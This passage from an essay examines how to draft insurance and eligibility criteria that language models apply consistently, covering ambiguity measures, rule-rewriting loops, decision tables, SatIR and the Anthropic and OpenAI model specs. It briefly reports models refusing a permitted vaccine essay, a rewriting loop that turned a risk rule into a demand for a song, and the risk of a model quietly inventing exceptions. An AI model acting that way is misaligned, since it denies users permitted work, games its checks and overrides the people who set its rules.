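One remedy is to keep the rule's wording and tell every model how to interpret it. He et al. tested all twelve instructions on the five rules their panel of models had disagreed about most, using 5,000 conversations. The table gives the average entropy for each rule.

| The response must... | No instruction | Most helpful instruction | Least helpful instruction |
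|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Indicate a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Each of the five rules had an instruction that helped a lot, but no instruction was best for all of them. Treating lists as complete worked best for the rules on equality and human control, but was the least helpful for the rule on assumptions. The two increases in the last column are small enough to be due to chance.

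Limiting the permitted readings can increase entropy, although He and colleagues argue that in principle it can't, because fewer readings leave less room for disagreement. If eleven of twelve interpreters say yes, and an organisation keeps only the dissenter and one of the others, the entropy rises from 0.41 to 1. The redrafted therapy criterion limits the permitted readings by letting the model use the purpose only to choose between possible meanings, so the insurer would have to test whether that instruction makes models agree more.

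### Rewriting the rule in a loop

The other remedy is to change the rule, which He and colleagues automated for the five rules on which the twelve instructions produced the most disagreement. A small model receives a rule and three conversations on which the interpreters disagreed, and writes ten new versions of the rule. Qwen2.5-32B then judges other difficult conversations under each version, once per instruction, and the version with the lowest average entropy goes into the next round. The loop stops after ten rounds, or earlier if a round improves the average by less than 0.01.

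They also trained the rewriting model with reinforcement learning. Four fifths of the reward depended on agreement among the interpreters, and one fifth on staying close to the original text. This method produced the best revisions, which are shown here in shortened form with their entropy on 5,000 new conversations.

| Original: the response must... | Revision: the response must... | Before | After |
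|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and slavery | Not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation and property | Not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and religion | Not contain content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
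| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These small edits produce large improvements, but they can also weaken a rule, as the torture rule shows. A bread recipe doesn't oppose torture, so it arguably breaks the original rule, but it clearly satisfies the revised one. The interpreters agree more on the revised rule because it requires less. Seven people judged whether each revision had kept the original meaning, and two or three of them did not think this one had.

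Entropy also doesn't show which verdict the interpreters agree on. If they now fail the bread recipe in all twelve readings because it doesn't prioritise reducing global risks, the entropy is zero even though the rule is useless for judging recipes.

The version of the loop without training made a worse mistake when it changed the rule on long-term risks into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". People can easily agree on whether a response contains a song. The model had presumably fitted the rule to the few conversations it saw, although its instructions warned against this.

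### Agreement on the wrong answer

He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule matches its author's intent. This is the main objection to using disagreement as a guide. Disagreement finds unclear wording, as in the cases of C and E, but tends to miss clear wording that lacks an exception, as in the case of patient B. Under the original therapy criterion, nearly every reader would say that four weeks is less than six. Perhaps one interpreter in twelve, the one instructed to serve the criterion's purpose, would approve the operation. That gives an entropy of 0.41, and the rewriting loop used only cases with at least 0.9, so it would have skipped B.

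Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, provide some evidence on how often this happens. They generated requests that force a choice between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. Then they looked for requests where all five OpenAI models they tested broke the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. A majority vote of three judge models decided whether a response broke the Spec. All five models broke it on 9.7% of the requests where their behaviour differed most, and on 0.7% of those where it differed least.

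Disagreement between models is a good place to start looking, but it misses mistakes that all the models share. For example, every model refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Spec told models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The judges agreed with each other only moderately (0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so some of these violations are debatable.

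A drafter can also compare the models' labels with labels from people who know what the author wanted. If the models disagree with each other, the wording probably needs clarifying. If they agree with each other but not with those people, the wording may be clear but wrong, in which case clarifying it further won't help. Han and Kim's results show why a drafter needs both comparisons.

Experts' time is expensive, and showing them only the disputed cases saves some of it. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) did roughly this in *CoPE* to produce training data for a content moderation model. They labelled the same content under two paraphrases of a policy and had experts settle the cases where the labels differed. This finds ambiguous cases efficiently, but patient B would probably get the same label under both paraphrases and never reach an expert.

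An insurer should therefore also send its experts a random sample of unanimous cases, without showing them the models' answers. If the sample has 60 cases and the experts agree with the models on all of them, the true error rate among unanimous cases is probably below 5%.

### Writing cases that divide two drafts

Old files are a poor source of edge cases because most patients resemble patient A. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 read two versions of a policy and write cases that comply with one and violate the other. An insurer could do the same with the therapy criterion, using one draft that allows supervision "by video" and another that requires "live video". A model asked for a patient who meets only the first might well invent patient F, whose therapist watched recordings.

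Their measure can also detect silence. Each rater, a person or a model playing one, answers two questions: whether the policy permits the case, and whether it prohibits it. Suppose that a school bans AI for homework and a student uses AI to quiz herself on the course. A rater might say no to both, because the policy doesn't address this. Dong and colleagues count that as half a yes. If $\bar{x}$ is the average answer, the disagreement score is

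$$d = 4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x}).$$

When every rater says no to both questions, $\bar{x}$ is ½ and the score reaches its maximum of 1, even though the raters agree. If they had answered only "Does the policy prohibit this?", their unanimous no would have hidden the gap.

Simulated raters can partly stand in for people. Dong and colleagues found that simulated and human scores correlated substantially, but they checked this only on university policies about speech. Asking a model directly how ambiguous a policy is worked badly on texts written to mislead, such as policies that sound decisive but divide people in practice. If an insurer asks a chatbot whether a criterion is clear, the answer may reflect the criterion's tone instead of its clarity.

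Early evidence also suggests that ambiguity measured in advance predicts real disputes. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hall and Paschal in which a model scored the clarity of contracts on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Given one contract that later led to a dispute and one that didn't, the model would rate the disputed one as less clear about 75% of the time.

### Decision tables

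Generated cases are a sample, and a sample can miss things. If a criterion depends on a few yes-or-no conditions, its author can check every combination instead. Suppose an early draft of the therapy criterion has three rules:

- If the patient improved, the requirement is not met.
- If the patient finished six weeks without improving, it is met.
- If the patient did not improve and therapy was doing harm, it is met.

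Three conditions have $2^3 = 8$ combinations.

| Finished six weeks? | Improved? | Therapy doing harm? | Answer under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Not met |
| Yes | Yes | No | Not met |
| Yes | No | Yes | Met |
| Yes | No | No | Met |
| No | Yes | Yes | Not met |
| No | Yes | No | Not met |
| No | No | Yes | Met |
| No | No | No | **Undecided** |

The last row describes someone who gave up early for a reason unrelated to the treatment, such as a new job. The author surely wants "not met", and most readers would assume it, but no rule in the draft covers this case. Adding "otherwise, it is not met" fixes this.

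The completed rows are also worth checking. In the first, a patient has improved and therapy is doing harm. This can happen, though it sounds impossible, when a patient's pain falls while one foot grows weaker. All readers would agree on "not met", so a measure of disagreement would miss this case, but an author who has to fill in the row might ask which patients it could describe.

Tables grow quickly as conditions are added. The redraft has three conditions and an exception, and each can be true, false or unknown, which makes $3^4 = 81$ rows. Nobody needs to write them out, because the redraft's formula gives an answer for each: 29 are "met", 19 are "not met" and 33 are "cannot be determined". For longer criteria, a program can check for rows with no answer or rows where two rules give different answers. But a table covers only the conditions its author thought of. None of the 81 rows shows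 the problem with Patient F, which is doubt about what counts as a session.

### Translating criteria into logic

Translating a criterion into formal logic extends the same check to numbers, dates and long lists of conditions. It also requires choosing one meaning wherever the wording allows several. In *SatIR*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) used language models to do this for clinical trial eligibility criteria, which can include dozens of conditions.

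The system, also called SatIR, first rewrites each trial's criteria as separate sentences and turns exclusions into requirements. It then links medical terms to SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of over 350,000 concepts, and writes formulas such as "current hemoglobin A1c < 7.0". A typical trial takes about 360 lines. The system converts patients' records in a similar way, and an ordinary database search finds the trials whose formulas a patient satisfies. If the system can't express a condition, such as "adequate social support for follow-up", in standard terms, the search ignores it instead of excluding people because of it.

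Missing facts need a default here as well. SatIR assumes that a record would mention any important fact, and a language model judges which facts count as important. A patient whose record says only "appendicitis" can match a trial for acute appendicitis, since a doctor might leave out "acute". The same patient can't match a trial for a ruptured appendix, which any doctor would have noted. This default is reasonable for a search, because somebody will check the patient again before enrolment, but it would be riskier for the Korean cancer-drug claims.

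Zhou and colleagues tested SatIR on 59 invented patients and 3,621 real trials. It found an average of 3.25 suitable trials for each patient's main complaint, compared with 2.17 for TrialGPT, an earlier system that searches for similar text. GPT-5 judged which trials were suitable. Two clinicians reviewed 27 of its judgments; one accepted 25 and the other 24. On another set of patients, officially labelled by human assessors, SatIR found between 45% and 54% of the suitable trials, and TrialGPT found between 14% and 27%. TrialGPT found a larger share than SatIR under the first set's original labels, but Zhou and colleagues point out that those labels were incomplete and based on a different test of eligibility.

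The database search is guaranteed to find every trial whose formulas the patient satisfies, but the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the formulas. The researchers examined 57 clear failures and traced 14 to the translation of patients' records and 13 to the translation of trials. In one failure, a trial accepted patients "over 15 years", but the system wrote this as "age > 15", which excluded a patient aged exactly 15.

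Zhou and colleagues classify this as a translation error, but it is arguably an ambiguity in the criterion. Someone aged 15 and three months has lived for over 15 years, but many people would say "over 15" starts at 16. A trial in *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) has a similar problem. It accepts "Adult patients (age >18 years)", and an 18-year-old is an adult in most countries but fails the test in brackets. A model translating either criterion has to choose an interpretation, and unless it reports the choice, the formula will look more certain than the original text.

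Stanford's *Failure Case Analysis*, a web page about SatIR, emphasises that such errors are easy to fix. Correcting the rule for translating "over 15" corrects every trial that uses the same pattern, with no need to re-evaluate the whole collection. This is an advantage over asking a model about each patient separately, where a mistake in one case reveals little about the next. But if another trial's author meant "over 15" to start at 16, the fix makes that trial's formula wrong, so it would be wise to recheck the affected trials.

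### Benefits rules as code

Some governments want to publish an official version of their rules that computers can apply, an approach called *rules as code*. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes four experiments testing whether language models could help with this for two American programmes, SNAP (food stamps) and Medicaid (health insurance, mainly for people with low incomes). The experiments covered policies from seven states and ran from June 2024 to February 2025.

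The models did better when the logic was simple and the prompt detailed. They needed extra information and human review for anything complex. In one experiment, chatbots and GPT-4o answered eligibility questions, and two evaluators scored the answers from 1 to 5 for completeness. Questions about a single condition, such as income, averaged 3.1. Questions about everything required to qualify averaged 2.0, so the models often left conditions out.

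Newer models write code far better than GPT-4o did, so these results are mostly of historical interest. Review is still needed, though, because if a state's manual doesn't say whether an income exactly at the limit qualifies, even a better programmer can't find the answer there. Digital Government Hub envisions officials reviewing the legal text, a plain-language version of the logic and the code side by side, so they could notice how the code settles such cases before the system decides any. At the time of the study, no US government agency had made its eligibility code open source, so outsiders couldn't check this.

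### Test cases on either side of each limit

A trial meant for patients aged 15 and over should accept a patient aged exactly 15 and reject one aged 14. Testing that pair would have exposed SatIR's mistake, because the formula "age > 15" rejects both. Every limit in a criterion can have a pair of cases like this, identical except for one detail that should change the answer. The pairs in the table below are for the redrafted therapy criterion. Except where the table shows a different value, the patient attended 10 half-hour sessions over 50 days and the pain score stayed at 8.

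| Detail that changes | Should be "met" | Should be "not met" |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sessions | 10 | 9 |
| Day of the last session | 36 | 35, because the patient moved away |
| Fall in the pain score | 1 point | 2 points |
| Length of the fifth session | 20 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Date of the first session, for a request on 1 December 2026 | 2 December 2025 | 1 December 2025 |

Writing these cases also helps find gaps. The second pair needs a reason for stopping, because without one the redraft's answer is "cannot be determined". The last pair exposes a flaw in the redraft, which counts only sessions in "the 12 months ending on the day of the request". Strictly, those 12 months begin on 2 December, but a reviewer could easily start from the 1st. The insurer should decide which date it means and state it in the criterion.

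A model should get credit for a pair only if it answers both cases correctly, because a model that refuses everybody would pass every test in the right-hand column. The model should also answer each case several times. If it gets a case wrong one time in ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, and it takes 22 runs to have about a 90% chance of catching it. Some cases should be full-length records instead of short summaries.

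The insurer needs to rerun the tests whenever the model changes, because a new version may read the same words more literally or less literally. It should also rerun them after any edit to the criterion. Some of the test cases should be ones that nobody consulted while editing, so that the wording isn't fitted to the tests, as happened when the rule on long-term risks became a rule about songs. When a reviewer settles a new kind of case, such as patient F's, the insurer can add the file and the decision to the tests, along with a matching file in which the therapist watched live.

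## Whether every edge case must be written out

The redrafted therapy criterion is far longer than the original, and it still doesn't settle patient F's case. Anyone who has to write criteria like this may wonder how much of the work is necessary. The argument for doing it has four premises:

1. The model will decide by the wording.
2. The wording and the author's intention come apart in cases that the author can foresee.
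3. In a regulated decision, whoever applies the criteria may not quietly fill the gap.
4. Drafters can foresee enough of these cases for the effort to pay.

If all four are true, drafters should write out the edge cases they can foresee. This doesn't mean they must write out every edge case, because they can't write down cases they haven't thought of.

### Will the model decide by the wording?

Models' decisions are the best support for this premise. Claude 3 Opus usually decided by a rule's wording when it conflicted with the rule's purpose, and most models refused to spend a cent more than the friend's limit on flour.

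Those models are old, and newer ones may need fewer listed cases. Anthropic advises users of Claude Fable 5 to write shorter instructions and explain their reasons. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar change. Some rules in the Model Spec were included because earlier models couldn't reliably work out the right behaviour from general principles. One told models to show their working before answering a hard calculation, which current models learn to do without the rule. OpenAI writes that this reason for explicit rules is "becoming less true over time". An insurer that writes thirty exceptions today might not need them with next year's model.

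OpenAI nevertheless thinks that explicit rules will remain necessary. In mathematics, intelligence can often replace detailed rules because there is an objective test of success. But intelligence doesn't determine how to trade one value against another, and a model rarely knows a user's full situation. A more capable model should more easily infer that the insurer doesn't want therapy to keep harming patient B. But if the insurer has never decided whether B should try injections before surgery, the model can't infer what the insurer wants.

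The premise is also too strong as a claim about all models. Gemini 1.5 Pro didn't consistently decide by either wording or purpose, and the models that read the Korean cancer-drug files often supplied facts that weren't in them. But the argument only requires that an author can't count on the model to depart from the wording in exactly the cases where the author would. If a model reads an exception into the criterion only some of the time, the author has at least as much reason to write the exception down.

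### Can authors foresee the cases?

The insurer could easily have foreseen patient B, because any physical therapist could have told it that exercise makes some patients worse. Many of the questions Minnesota's hospitals sent to their committee were similarly ordinary, such as whether a broken finger is a serious injury.

A case can look obvious in hindsight, though, and still be hard to find beforehand. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, calculate how many outputs a developer has to read to discover that a prompt lacks a requirement. Let $p_r$ be the share of inputs for which the requirement matters, $p_v$ the chance that the model then violates it, and $p_n$ the chance that the developer notices. If the inputs are independent, the number needed to find the problem with probability $p_s$ is

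$$N = \frac{\log(1-p_s)}{\log(1 - p_r\,p_v\,p_n)}.$$

If a requirement matters for 20% of inputs and the model violates it on half of those, a developer who never misses a violation must read 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding one. For a rarer problem, the number is much higher. If therapy harms 2% of patients, the model always refuses them, and a supervisor reading the refusal notices the mistake half the time, the supervisor would have to read 299 files for the same chance of noticing it. This is a reason to invent difficult cases instead of waiting for them, as Dong and colleagues did with pairs of policies.

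Even a careful search will miss some cases, because of what Waismann called open texture. Other cases are easy to foresee but hard to decide. An insurer may know that therapists will start using recorded sessions but have no view on whether these should count. Writing out the case would force the insurer to decide before seeing any results, when it might decide better afterward.

### May whoever applies the criteria fill the gap?

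Suppose a model approves patient B by assuming an unwritten exception for harmful therapy. The result is probably what the insurer wanted, but another patient with the same file might get a different answer, and neither the patients nor the insurer could tell why.

Treating like cases alike protects people from the mood and prejudices of whoever handles their file. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture to government lawyers, UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025) counts consistency among the possible benefits of automation. An official who decides thousands of immigration or welfare claims can't compare each one with all the others, but an automated system can apply the same rule throughout. Language models don't provide this consistency automatically, as the refund requests showed.

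Giving reasons lets the person affected check a decision and dispute it. If the model marks B's requirement as "met" without mentioning the exception, a supervisor can't correct the exception, and the next patient can't ask for it. It is worse when the model fills a gap against the patient. If it doesn't count video sessions and gives no reason, patient E will never learn that the video was the problem.

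British law doesn't require public bodies to give reasons for every decision, but Sales explains that a statute or fairness may require them, and that courts are wary of reasons an official produces only after someone challenges the decision. Sales suggested in an earlier paper, *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024), that if an authority can't explain how its automated system works, courts may have to presume that the decision was unlawful and make a human official decide again. A language model can easily write reasons when it makes a decision, but they may not describe how it reached its answer.

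The opposing principle is that an official with discretion must be prepared to consider exceptional cases. The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology*, which the House of Lords decided in 1970. According to Wikipedia's article on the case, the company had spent £4 million on gas cylinders costing £20 each and wanted a government grant towards them. The Board of Trade could make such grants at its discretion, but its policy was to refuse them for items costing less than £25.

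This is a good example of an edge case, because the policy presumably existed to save the Board from processing trivial claims, and a claim for about 200,000 cylinders isn't trivial. The company still lost. The judges accepted that an authority handling many applications may adopt a policy precise enough to be called a rule, provided it remains willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An authority that refuses to listen *fetters its discretion*, which is unlawful.

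The Court of Appeal applied the principle in *Hippolyte v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), in a judgment by Lord Justice Singh. Jeanell Hippolyte had applied to stay in the United Kingdom under the Windrush Scheme, which is mainly for long-settled people from Commonwealth countries. The Home Office refused because she didn't meet a requirement of continuous residence. *Discretion restated* (2026), by the law firm Capsticks, reports that the Home Office later said it hadn't thought it appropriate to apply discretion because she had failed a mandatory requirement. That reasoning is circular, since the question was whether to waive that requirement.

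The lower court had found this unlawful but let the refusal stand because it thought the result would very likely have been the same. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It accepted that the Home Office might well refuse her again, but said that predicting how the Home Office would use its discretion wasn't the court's job. The Irish citizenship case was a dispute about what "continuous residence" meant, which better drafting could have prevented. In her case, no definition would have relieved the Home Office of its duty to consider waiving the requirement.

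Sales applies the principle to automated decisions. He warns that officials may rely on a system's output without thinking, and that someone will always have relevant circumstances that the system wasn't built for. Where the law gives an official discretion, it may be unlawful to let a system decide without that official's oversight. The system could instead sort the files and flag some for closer attention. Oversight is meaningful only if the official has the authority and competence to change the result and considers all the relevant information. In *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice*, Daly discusses three British systems, used in immigration, welfare and exam grading, that public bodies withdrew or substantially changed in a single summer. He argues that relying too heavily on automation removes the individual discretion that makes government decisions legitimate.

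These principles conflict less than they seem to. The rule against fettering requires someone with authority to consider an exception openly, so a model may not invent one and keep quiet about it. The premise still holds, but it would be a mistake to treat a list of exceptions as complete, however many an official writes down.

Sales also says that courts increasingly favour consistent policies, as long as these leave room for unusual cases. People can sometimes insist that an authority follow its own policy. This all applies to public bodies that have discretion by law. A benefits officer who applies a fixed statutory income limit may have no discretion. A private insurer is bound mainly by its contracts and its regulators, so it may be free to choose whether anyone can waive the six weeks. It should state its choice, because the model can't deduce it from the wording.

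### Does the effort pay?

The legal economist Louis Kaplow gave the classic account of these costs in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). A *rule*, such as a speed limit, settles what the law requires before anyone acts. A *standard*, such as Montana's requirement to drive prudently, leaves much of that to whoever judges the case afterwards. Rules cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply each time a judge decides a case or a citizen tries to predict the decision.

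The choice therefore depends on how often a case will arise. Suppose that writing a clause costs $C$, that it will settle $n$ cases, and that deciding each one costs $s$ without the clause and $r$ with it. If the decisions are equally good either way, the clause pays for itself when

$$n(s - r) > C.$$

If the harm exception takes 20 hours of clinicians' time to write and shortens a reviewer's work on each patient like B from 30 minutes to 5, it saves as much time as it took to write after 48 such patients. An insurer that sees one such patient a week should write it. If a patient like F turns up once every two years, it makes more sense to send each one to a reviewer.

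Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from how detailed the criteria are. A rule with many exceptions can fit individual circumstances as closely as case-by-case judgment. Rules and standards differ in whether somebody works out the details before or after a case arises.

Language models can apply a long rule in seconds and help drafters find gaps in it. But they can also apply a standard in seconds. An insurer could just ask a model whether the patient had given therapy a fair try. If the insurer could trust the answers, much of the economic case for detailed rules would disappear.

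Yang and colleagues tested how models handle requirements that the prompt doesn't state. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. Each prompt stated only 10 of the 20 requirements for its task. Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini responded to the prompts, and programs or a judge model checked the responses against all 20.

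| | Result |
|---|---|
| Unstated requirements that models met at least 98% of the time | 41.1% |
| The same, for requirements about format | 70.7% |
| The same, for requirements that apply only in some cases | 22.9% |
| Average accuracy with one requirement stated | 98.7% |
| GPT-4o's average accuracy with 19 stated together | 85.0% |
| Llama's average accuracy with 19 stated together | 79.7% |

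The requirements that apply only in some cases, such as warning travellers about the weather, are the closest to edge cases. Models guessed these least often, which supports writing them out. But o3-mini, the strongest of the three models, guessed about a fifth more of the unstated requirements than Llama did, which gives some support to the objection that newer models need less spelled out.

The last two rows are evidence against writing everything out. At an average of 85%, a response would meet all 19 requirements only about 5% of the time if failures were independent. At the accuracy models achieved on single requirements, it would do so 78% of the time. Failures probably cluster, so the true figure may be higher than 5%. Some requirements conflicted, but models also dropped some that had no obvious conflict with others. GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples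 fell by 81.3%.

This doesn't show that the redrafted therapy criterion is too long. Yang's models had to satisfy every requirement in a single piece of writing, whereas an insurer can ask about each condition separately. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably handle long prompts better. Still, an insurer shouldn't assume that adding a clause won't change how the model handles the others.

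Yang and colleagues propose leaving out requirements the model meets without being told. A program that searched for the best subset of requirements to state raised average accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%. Developers seem to choose this subset poorly, since models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts even when they were left unstated. But unstated requirements are more fragile. When a developer switched to another version of the same model, 5.9% of them lost more than 20% in accuracy, nearly twice the share for stated ones. People also read decision criteria, and Patient B needs to know about the harm exception even if the model would have applied it unprompted.

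Another objection is that a complete list is impossible in principle. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) develops this objection by comparing the goals that designers give an AI system to the incomplete contracts that economists study. In its example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and someone later puts a vase in its path. The robot's goal doesn't mention vases, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker whose contract also doesn't mention vases would walk around it, because law and custom supply the missing terms and the worker knows roughly what they are.

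This account supports the argument's first premise but undermines its conclusion. A machine without access to the implied terms will do what its instructions literally reward. But no contract is complete, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommend building systems that can learn and apply the surrounding norms. Language models do this to some extent, because they learn from human writing that people dislike broken vases. They are less likely to have learned a particular insurer's customs, or whether the insurer allows them to act on what they infer.

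Writing out edge cases also leads to a regress. Defining "session" settled patient E's case, but the words "by video" raised the question about patient F. Defining "by video" would take more words, which would need interpreting too. Hart made the same point about the principles that courts use to interpret statutes, which are themselves general rules in general language, but he added that they can reduce uncertainty even though they can't eliminate it. Similarly, a clause seems worth writing if it leaves fewer doubtful cases than there were before. A drafter can stop the regress at any point with a default that sends the remaining cases to a person.

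### Stating purposes and training judgment

The main alternative to writing out every edge case is to tell the model what a rule is for and train it to use good judgment. OpenAI and Anthropic now take a version of this approach to their models' general behaviour.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic was moving away from training Claude on a simple list of principles and had written a long document explaining the reasons for the behaviour it wanted. In that document, *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that clear rules are more predictable and transparent, make violations easier to identify, don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and make a model harder to manipulate. But situations often arise that the rules weren't written for, and following the rules rigidly can then defeat their purpose. Anthropic therefore generally prefers judgment,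 and tries to explain the rules it does impose.

Its two reasons are that Claude is capable enough to deserve the trust people give an experienced professional, and that unexplained rules may teach the wrong lesson. If Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this wouldn't help, Claude might come to see itself as something that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Askell and Carlsmith worry that such a trait would spread to other situations.

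The constitution asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, but someone who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want new content. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It should also respect the reasonable product decisions of the businesses that use it. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can say so but should still fix the bug the user's way.

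OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

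The new Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), criticises models that follow instructions "only literally", because they fail in cases that nobody fully anticipated. It also criticises a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the person's judgment with the model's own. The model should instead point out what the person may have overlooked, without treating its guess about what they would decide as their decision. The same approach applies to instructions from developers.

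Neither document is about insurance criteria, but both seem to recommend something similar for patient B. The model should tell the insurer that the criterion produces a result the insurer probably didn't intend, and shouldn't approve the operation on its own authority. The redraft's instruction to answer "not met" and flag the file does this. So the alternative differs less from the redraft than it first appears to, at least when the person who wrote the criterion is available to ask.

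Both companies also keep some firm rules. Anthropic thinks rules make most sense when errors would do serious harm, when individual judgment may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. OpenAI compares its Spec to a constitution that needs case law, since general principles can't anticipate every dispute. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. If he is right, a document based on purposes needs well-chosen edge cases as much as a list of rules does.

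The approach also depends on the training working. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and Anthropic says much the same about Claude and its constitution. An insurer has even less control. It can state its purposes in a prompt, but unless it fine-tunes a model on its own reviewers' decisions and their explanations, it has to accept the judgment somebody else trained.

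### Which criteria favour which approach

| Kind of criterion | Example | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| The case recurs and the author has a view | Whether live video therapy counts | Writing the case out |
| Nobody applying the rule may waive it | A statutory income limit | Exact wording, including at the limit itself |
| The law gives an official discretion | Continuous residence under the Windrush Scheme | A written rule, and an official who considers exceptions |
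| Circumstances vary widely and rarely repeat | Whether a dose was reasonable | A stated purpose and a qualified person's judgment |
| Mistakes are cheap and easy to reverse | Which bugs a model should report | A stated purpose and the model's judgment |

The harm a mistake could do matters as much as how often the case arises. Kaplow's calculation suggests leaving rare cases to judgment, but if a wrong answer could leave a patient permanently disabled, one case may justify a clause. A clause is less necessary when the decision can be reversed. If the model leaves out a bug today, a software team can still look at it tomorrow, so the team loses little by relying on the model's judgment and correcting it.

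It is harder to decide how much to write out when people have an incentive to get around the criteria. If the insurer asks only whether a patient gave therapy a fair try, a clinic can learn which phrases persuade the model. A minimum of 10 sessions is harder to get around with wording, but a clinic can meet it with ten perfunctory sessions of exactly 20 minutes. Writing out more cases would help against persuasive wording but do little against perfunctory sessions, because those files meet every condition. To catch them, someone has to compare the files with the purpose of the rule.

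A single criterion can also need both approaches. In the therapy criterion, the insurer can decide the number of sessions and whether video sessions count in advance, because it has views on these questions and they will recur. Improvement is harder to define in advance, because a list of everything a pain score can miss would be long and probably incomplete. The insurer could have a model check the sessions and dates, and have a doctor who knows why the criterion includes improvement judge whether the patient has improved.
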